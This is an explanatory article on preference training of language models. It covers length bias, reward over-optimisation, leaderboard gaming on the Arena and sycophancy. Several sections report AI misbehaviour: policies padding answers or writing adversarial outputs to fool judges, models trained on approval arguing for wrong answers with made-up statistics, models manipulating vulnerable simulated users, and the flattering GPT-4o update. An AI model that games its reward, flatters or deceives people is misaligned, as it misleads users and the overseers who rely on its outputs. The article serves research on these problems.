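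OpenAI's next summarisation project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), instead asked labelers to imagine that each summary had a budget equal to its own length and to choose the one that used its budget better. With this instruction, which Arena voters do not receive, length had no significant effect on the labelers' judgments.

### From a slight skew to a doubling

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, returned to the Reddit summaries and found that the preferred ones were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. After reinforcement learning, the policy's summaries were twice as long as before, and far longer than both the preferred and the rejected summaries. The policy also copied longer sequences from the posts, again exaggerating a slight preference in the data.

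In the votes on a helpful assistant's answers, about 8% of preferred answers and about 8% of rejected ones matched the team's test for a list. After training, about half of the policy's answers did. Since the votes showed no visible preference for lists, the reward models must have learned to favor them some other way. Perhaps lists went together with something that voters did like, or perhaps the reward models extrapolated badly once the policy began writing unfamiliar answers. Under the two-trait calculation, lists could also increase without being rewarded themselves.

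One faulty reward model can't explain these results. The team pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, turned each into a reward model, and averaged their scores. Reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers best out of 16 more than half the time, so averaging removed many individual errors. But optimizing the averaged reward still produced the longer summaries and the lists. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this with a proof that, as more reward models with a shared bias are added to the average, the policy converges on the one that is optimal for the biased reward.

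Whether outputs became longer or shorter depended on the reward. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded news summaries for staying consistent with the article, the summaries became shorter and mentioned fewer numbers, which left less in them that could be wrong.

### Longer answers without a reward model

A model trained with DPO can write much longer answers than the ones people voted on, even though DPO trains only on answers already in the dataset. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found this in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's public set of assistant conversations. In the conversations, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The trained model's answers were about twice as long on average, and a smaller β made them longer still, as the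 formula for the length shift predicts.

Most of the growth in answer length came early in training. In a run with β = 0.1, length nearly doubled within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Further training made answers longer and moved the model further from the starting model, but did not improve the win rate.

To explain the growth, Park and colleagues examined DPO's implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between the trained and starting models' probabilities for an answer. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained model's own answers. They conclude that the bias appears when the trained model moves outside its training data, much as it does with an explicit reward model.

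The contrast is probably weaker evidence than it looks. The log ratio for an answer is a sum over its tokens. When the trained model writes the answer, each token adds a positive amount on average, because the trained model tends to give the tokens it picks a higher probability than the starting model does. Longer answers would tend to get a higher implicit reward even if the model had no length bias. This argument doesn't affect the doubling itself.

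The DPO loss may also contribute. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the loss is sensitive to the lengths of the two answers, and reports that training with a modified loss made answers 10% to 40% shorter and improved performance. If so, some of the growth in length comes from the algorithm and would remain even if the votes were unbiased.

Singhal and colleagues also ran DPO on their three datasets. Answers grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack, and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. All three increases were smaller than with PPO, so leaving out the reward model reduced the growth in these runs but didn't prevent it.

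### Newer models and what developers do

Newer models can still grow much longer through preference training. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models from 2025 with GRPO, using prompts from the Arena. Their reward model was the Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the newer reward models with less length bias. They tested the results on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts from the Arena that an LLM judge scores:

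| Model | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard tokens | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| GRPO with rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

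Ordinary training doubled the length of both models' Arena-Hard answers. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model's answers became 2.7 times as long while its score fell. The rescaled version shrinks an answer's reward according to its length relative to other answers to the same prompt. With this version, the 8B model's answers stayed almost the same length, and it scored at least as well on both tests as it did with ordinary training. At least in the judges' view, then, the improvement didn't require the extra tokens.

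The growth isn't always this large. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been through preference training, with a reward model and different mixtures of prompts. The model's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 668 tokens before this training, 729 after training on chat prompts, and 400 after training on maths prompts. On a maths test, answer length changed little with any of the mixtures. Controlling for length and formatting on Arena-Hard lowered the win rates of the models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points and did not change their order, so most of their measured improvement remained.

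Replacing overall preferences with a checklist doesn't necessarily stop answers from getting longer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with meeting criteria that required something to be absent. The evidence is correlational, but the likely explanation is that an answer covering more topics has more chances to satisfy the list. Such an answer also makes more claims that could be false.

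According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* report (2025), response length "can rapidly increase" during preference training with the basic reward. To counter this, NVIDIA compares several responses to the same prompt and adjusts their rewards in favour of the shorter ones, including those with shorter reasoning before the answer. The adjustments add up to zero within each group, and only responses with high quality scores receive a further bonus for conciseness. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

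Choosing how strongly to reward conciseness is harder for open-ended questions than for maths. As *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) explains, correct solutions to a maths problem all earn the same reward, so a developer can favour the shortest. Two essays rarely have the same quality, so the developer has to decide how much quality to give up for a shorter one.

*How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions, using one reward based on a judge's verdict and another for staying close to the length of a reference answer. With the length reward, Qwen3 8B matched the reference length almost exactly and scored 48.6 on the paper's benchmark. In a preliminary run without it, the answers were 53% longer than the references and scored 67.0. The paper treats the extra length as a way of gaming the judge. But if some of the added text made the instructions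 easier to follow, the length reward removed that too, and the benchmark score doesn't show whether this happened.

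## Over-optimising a proxy for human judgment

When training makes answers longer and a judge scores them higher, the answers may have improved, or the policy may only have learned what the judge scores highly. Early in training, both usually happen. If the developer keeps training against the same reward, the result can be over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising after the answers stop improving, and the answers can eventually get worse.

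Over-optimisation requires both an error in the reward and enough optimisation to exploit it. A bias is one such error, and it exists before training starts. A reward model that slightly overrates padding does little harm when it picks between two similar answers, but it can do a lot of harm when it picks among thousands.

In reward hacking, a policy earns reward in a way the developer didn't intend, for example by padding its answers. The policy can still improve overall if better content adds more than the padding takes away. Over-optimisation starts when the policy stops improving overall.

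Overfitting is a different problem from over-optimisation. An overfitted reward model has memorised chance patterns in its training pairs, so it predicts new votes badly even on answers similar to those it was trained on. A reward model can predict those votes well and still fail on the unfamiliar answers a policy writes after heavy training.

Over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the name to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control.

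### A model in place of the voters

To see when answers stop improving, a researcher has to measure their quality throughout training, and collecting that many human votes is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human voters with a "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true quality of the answers.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following project. The team used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using best-of-N in some runs and PPO in others, and tracked both the proxy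 and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. A developer who could see only the proxy score would have thought training was still going well.

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the distance from the starting model, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Two simple formulas fit the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

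Here $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly it bends down later. This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient from earlier sections. Both numbers depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on N:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

With N = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84, so $d$ is about 1.35. The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, is zero. This happens at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$.

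Take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ as an invented example. The peak is then at $d=2$, a KL of 4, which corresponds to about 150 samples:

| N | KL | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat near the top, so stopping too early loses little of the gain. Best-of-16 gets 90% of the possible gain with about a ninth of the samples needed for all of it.

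The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. By these formulas, best-of-N loses its whole gain at four times the KL of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times the KL of its own. The same KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N, both to improve the answers and to make them worse.

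The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves bent down less. More comparisons also helped, once there were at least about 2,000. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but repeating the same ones four times did not help. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same KL.

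Gao and colleagues use length to explain why the curves turn down. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn that longer is better without limit, and continue to reward length after extra text has stopped helping. They mention in a footnote that they had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

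### The same curve in DPO and in newer models

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results follow a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

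As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates generally rose and then fell. With weak KL constraints, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, got worse almost immediately. The largest, with 6.9 billion, declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates well, although a plain quadratic in $d$ fit them about as well.

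Length accounted for only part of the over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added the length correction that Park and colleagues had proposed for DPO, the model still over-optimised, perhaps even more. One possible reason is bias substitution, in which a policy that can no longer gain from length exploits some other error.

GPT-4's bias toward long answers may have distorted these curves. If GPT-4 scored long answers too highly, the true peak came earlier than the measured one.

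Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used prompts from the Arena to study how much optimisation a given number of votes can support. Their gold standard was a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 candidate answers per prompt.

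In a simplified model where the quality of answers is normally distributed, they proved that the best possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. When $K$ is small, more optimisation helps. Once $K$ reaches about $\ln M$, the votes contain no more information for the optimiser to use, and a larger budget only adds risk.

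If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Going from 300,000 to 3 million would add about 9%.

In the experiments, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold scores for the smallest proxy, but plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weak there. It was somewhat stronger with the larger proxies. The evidence that gains grow very slowly with data is much stronger. Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the number of votes or the variety of prompts mattered more.

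### Two gaps

All these experiments use a model's scores to measure quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a second source of over-optimisation, because human labels may not match what people want.

A reward model may predict the votes badly (the prediction gap), and the votes may also favour answers that are not the best ones (the judgment gap).

For length, both gaps fit on the Bradley-Terry scale. Take a long and a short version of the same answer, and let $\Delta r$ be how much higher the reward model scores the long one. As before, $p$ is the share of voters who choose the long version, and $q$ is the share who would still choose it if fully informed. Then

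$$\underbrace{\Delta r-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}_{\text{total error}}=\underbrace{\Delta r-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}_{\text{prediction gap}}+\underbrace{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}_{\text{judgment gap}}$$

The judgment gap is the length bias $b$ defined earlier. If $\Delta r$ is 0.90, $p$ is 60% and $q$ is 52%, the reward model overrates the long version by 0.82. The prediction gap accounts for 0.49 of this and the judgment gap for 0.33.

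A developer can find the prediction gap by collecting votes on the policy's new answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models had such a gap, because they usually gave padded answers the higher score when people didn't prefer them. If a policy trained on such a reward starts to pad its answers, people will vote against them, and the developer can train the next reward model on those votes.

More votes won't reveal the judgment gap. If hurried voters take length as a sign of thoroughness, new voters in the same hurry will too, so padded answers will win again and the reward model will seem right.

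The gap between voters' judgments and the actual quality of answers can also grow during training. Voters may be nearly unbiased about the answers that models ordinarily write, but a policy trained to win their approval may learn to produce answers that they judge much less accurately.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar problem with LLM judges. Policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict also scored highly with the study's gold-standard judge. They did so by writing adversarial outputs, which exploit weaknesses in a judge, and these outputs also did well on Arena-Hard. A plot of the gold-standard scores would have shown these policies improving.

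### Training that made wrong answers convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a gap between what people approved and what was correct, using tasks with known right answers.

In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and would take roughly fifteen minutes to read. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

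The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three rewards. For the story questions, one reward model learned from Arena votes and another from human judgments of arguments in the same task. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests. The table shows how much more often people approved the trained model's answers, and how often they accepted wrong ones:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
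|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, task judgments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The evaluators spent about as much time on the trained models' answers and wrote slightly more tests for their programs, so they hadn't become careless. But some wrong programs now passed every test an evaluator wrote, and the code was harder to read. On the story questions, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. One evaluator agreed with an answer because of statistics the model had made up.

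A later check of the code weakens the conclusion. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the story. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model had no basis for scoring correctness.

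Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Arena votes, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the three settings. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut off before the end.

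Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that real evaluators can't check a long article in a few minutes either.

The reply's point about people is fair, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the policy. The original title is therefore too strong a claim about ordinary preference training. The human measurements still matter, because people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. The two studies suggest that training makes answers more persuasive when the reward can't detect whether they are right, and can make them more accurate when the reward can detect this. An Arena vote is closer to the first case when the voter asks about an unfamiliar subject and doesn't check the replies.

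Average approval can also hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Votes from a random sample of users would mostly come from the other 98%.

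### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, partly on user approval. It released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025 but had to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use memory, fresher data, and a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

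Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

By Sunday, two days of usage data and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and could block a release because of a model's behaviour, even if user trials looked good.

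The episode shows that user approval is a weak test of a model trained to win approval. The user trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it missed the same problem as the new reward. More of the same data would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update. The useful evidence came from testers' impressions and, after release, a wider range of signals.

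OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separates them, so it is unclear how much harm the thumbs reward did on its own. A thumbs-up also differs from a preference vote because it rates one answer without comparing it to another. OpenAI published no curve showing how quality changed over training, so the cause may have been a badly weighted reward rather than too much optimisation of a reasonable one.

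Other evidence on approval and sycophancy is mixed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers optimised answers against the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, the policy increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's opinions and repeated the user's mistakes. But best-of-N sampling with the same preference model made another model less likely to repeat users' mistakes or change its answers to suit their beliefs. Approval can reward honesty as well as flattery, depending on the votes and on which answers the model can write.

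### Must enough optimisation ruin any proxy?

Optimising a proxy for human judgment doesn't have to make answers worse, though people sometimes take Goodhart's law to mean that it must. They reason that every proxy is wrong somewhere, and that a strong enough optimiser will find the places where it is most wrong. But an answer can score too high and still be very good. A reward that scores every answer too high does no harm if it ranks them all correctly.

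Suppose the reward equals quality plus an error, and both are normally distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that, for very high rewards, each extra point of reward then brings about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

points of quality, where $a$ is the variance of quality, $b$ is the variance of the error and $c$ is their covariance. If the error is unrelated to quality and varies just as much, half of every gain in reward is real, however far the optimisation goes. The reward becomes less and less informative about which of the top answers is best, but quality still rises.

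Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction above zero. Without that assumption, it can be negative. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, quality falls by a quarter of a point for every point the reward rises. Padding can have this effect if it greatly raises the reward model's score and makes answers worse.

The result also depends on how common extreme errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that further optimisation can be useless or harmful when errors are long-tailed, meaning that extreme values are unusually common. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that in the worst case, expected quality falls without limit.

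A KL penalty may not help against such errors. Suppose the starting model writes a certain nonsense string once in a million answers, and a faulty reward model scores it at 1,000. A policy that writes the string 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 from the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more generally that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality.

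The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly didn't seem to have heavy tails. Even when they searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, the rewards they found were modest. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty keeps improving the answers. But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and length bias is a good reason to doubt it, since extra length helps some answers and spoils others.

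A KL penalty helps with ordinary length bias if it is strong enough. In the earlier example, where the reward rose by 0.01 per token, training with a penalty of β = 0.5 raised the average answer length from 200 tokens to 250. If extra text is useful up to about 260 tokens, β = 0.5 is safe, but β = 0.1 would raise the average to 450. The developer can't determine from the reward alone where extra text stops being useful.

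No single setting suits every model. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained without a KL penalty toward the starting model over-optimised severely, at KL levels where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models did not collapse. Well-tuned training with the penalty kept models close to the starting model.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Stopping early also requires some way to tell when quality has peaked. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the DPO loss nor its accuracy on preference pairs predicted a model's win rate well, so a developer has to judge the model's answers directly.

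Retraining the reward model on fresh data can correct its errors. Stiennon and colleagues had already designed their summarisation method to be repeated, with new comparisons and a new reward model each time. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four such rounds on a small Pythia model, with a larger reward model in place of human voters. Heavy optimisation drove the gold score below zero after one round, but after four rounds the score stayed positive even at high KL.

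Keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the policy from the same point each round worked best. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. Improvements shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained with every method the team tried.

Wolf and colleagues' simulated voters were right by definition, so new labels could only bring the reward model closer to the truth. New labels from human voters bring it closer to their votes, even when those votes are mistaken. The Arena collects human votes continuously, so a developer can keep correcting a reward model that misjudges what voters like. But voters will keep preferring a language model that has learned to exploit their mistakes.

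## Training and selecting models to win Arena votes

A high Arena ranking influences "funding, launches, and PR cycles", according to TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Developers therefore have a reason to build models that appeal to Arena voters, even when those voters are mistaken. They can train on the prompts and votes the site collects, or use a reward model that predicts the votes. They can also test many private versions of a model on the site and publish the one that scores best.

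### Training on the Arena's own prompts

Large developers get a lot of Arena data by taking part. A company that serves its model through its own system sees every prompt visitors send it. Under the rules in early 2025, a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its model's battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Researchers at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, led this audit. They found that developers collect more data when they test more versions. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one version on the site and 19.4% with three.

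Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat one another's prompts. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

To find out how much Arena data helps, the audit team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on three mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. The rest of each mixture came from Cohere's own collection, which covers following instructions, other languages, maths and code. Every run used the same settings and lasted 1,300 steps of 128 examples each.

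The team then had each model answer the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard, and GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The models also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Arena data in the mixture | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. On the Bradley-Terry scale this is a gain of 1.18, or about 205 Arena points. The result doesn't justify expecting as large a gain on the Arena itself because, as Arena pointed out in its reply, Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and no human votes.

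The audit defends its use of Arena-Hard by citing a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard's rankings and the Arena's. But that correlation comes from models built for general use, and it may not hold for a model trained on data from the same source as the test. AlpacaEval's ranking also correlated well with the Arena's, yet one sentence in the prompt changed a model's score substantially.

### Overfitting or practice?

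The auditors interpret the result as a sign of overfitting, since the gains on Arena-Hard didn't carry over to MMLU. At least three other explanations could account for some or all of a higher win rate. The model may have already seen some of the test prompts, it may have learned to write in a style that GPT-4o rates higher, or it may have become better at answering the kind of question people ask chatbots.

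Repeated prompts probably explain only a small part of the gain. If 9% of the Arena-Hard prompts had a near-duplicate in the training data, and the model won on all of those instead of 23.5% of them, its overall win rate would rise by about 7 points. The actual rise was 26 points. Training data from many months would contain more repeats than data from one month, but the share of repeated prompts would have to be several times higher to explain the whole gain.

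Style is harder to rule out because the team reports unadjusted win rates, and GPT-4-class judges strongly favor long, formatted answers. The training also used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, so the model could pick up the layout of typical Arena answers without being rewarded for it.

The MMLU results don't settle the question. The test has about 14,000 questions, so chance could easily produce the 0.6-point drop with 70% Arena data. The 2.1-point drop with 30% is too large to be chance, but it's odd that the mixture with less Arena data lowered the score more. More importantly, MMLU measures whether a model can pick the right option out of four, so a model could become much better at explaining a contract or planning a holiday without scoring higher.

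A more informative test would have people compare the three models on questions from outside the Arena, such as those Scale AI collects during ordinary chats. If the model with 70% Arena data won there too, its training would look like useful practice, but if it won only on the Arena, it would be fair to call the result overfitting.

Arena conversations may not represent how people use language models elsewhere. The Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents, and its visitors are disproportionately software developers. In one released set of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of evaluations that keep part of their method or data private, warns that some models have overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on the Arena.

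The questions have also changed. Prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and maths and coding became more common. A developer with recent data can adapt its models to these changes, which presumably benefits many of the people asking the new questions. So the experiment shows that Arena data helps a model specialise, but not how much of that specialisation is good for users.

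### Tuning a model on predicted votes

A developer without enough votes can use a reward model to predict them. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works by having people vote at the end of the process. Few experiments include this step, because it is so expensive.

The team, which included several people who ran the Arena, chose nine popular reward models. They collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from the Arena and the rest from tests of knowledge and maths, and had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each. Every reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the team paired the answer a reward model scored highest, as the chosen answer, with a lower-scoring one, as the rejected answer. They picked the rejected answer by a random rank, which was the same for all nine reward models. They then trained nine copies of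 Llama with DPO, one on each reward model's pairs.

For six days in September 2024, the nine copies competed on the Arena against one another and three untuned Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes. The table gives the resulting scores, along with how often each reward model agreed with voters in a separate set of 16,038 Arena battles:

| Reward model | Agreement with voters | Agreement when the shorter answer had won | Arena score of the tuned model |
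|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 55.8% | 1,216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 54.0% | 1,209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 45.8% | 1,204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 54.0% | 1,200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 56.8% | 1,189 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4% | 54.7% | 1,176 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 56.6% | 54.5% | 1,173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 1,173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 59.3% | 62.7% | 1,172 |
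| Length alone | 59.8% | 6.1% | – |
| None (the original Llama 8B) | – | – | 1,178 |

The best reward model raised Llama's score by 38 points, enough to beat the original about 55% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times as large, scored only 12 points higher than this tuned model. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so four of the nine tuned models clearly improved on the original. The other five did not clearly improve, and four of them scored slightly below it.

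Larger reward models did not always produce higher scores. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest score, and the two Athene reward models produced the highest. Frick and some of his co-authors had helped build the language model also called Athene. Voters couldn't see which model was which, so this connection can't have influenced the votes, but it may have affected which reward models the team chose to test.

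### Which measures predicted the votes

A reward model's agreement with individual votes was the best predictor of how well a language model tuned with it would do. Across the nine reward models in the table, the correlation between this agreement and the final Arena score is about 0.71. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

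The researchers also compared each reward model's ranking of 20 well-known language models with the voters' ranking. The similarity of the two rankings had almost no correlation with the results of tuning. For example, the Gemma-based Skywork model's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking, but its choices matched only 56.6% of individual votes, and tuning Llama on those choices brought no benefit.

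Errors on individual pairs can cancel out in a ranking, but DPO trains on the individual pairs. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a shorter account of the experiment, therefore suggests measuring accuracy for a reward model used in training and rank correlation for a judge used to rank models.

Among the nine reward models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, then the standard test for reward models, tended to produce language models with lower Arena scores after tuning. Frick and colleagues criticise earlier tests for using pairs of answers in which someone has deliberately damaged the rejected answer or altered the prompt to force an error. These pairs differ from the ones a reward model has to judge in training, where both answers come from the same language model and may differ only slightly.

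However, the team had selected reward models that already did well on RewardBench. Within such a narrow range, a test can easily lose its predictive power or even correlate negatively with the outcome, much as height is a poor predictor of who will win among professional basketball players. So the negative correlation doesn't mean that a poor RewardBench score would have predicted a better result.

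The correlation of 0.71 also comes from only nine reward models, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.1 to 0.9. The team looked at many combinations of measures and categories, so the best of them will look somewhat better than it really is, as will the best of several private models on a leaderboard.

### Did length help?

Choosing answers by length alone agreed with voters 59.8% of the time, more often than three of the nine reward models did. One of those three, Nemotron, was the best of the nine at recognising when voters had preferred the shorter answer. The model tuned with Nemotron still came last, so resisting length bias was not enough to win votes.

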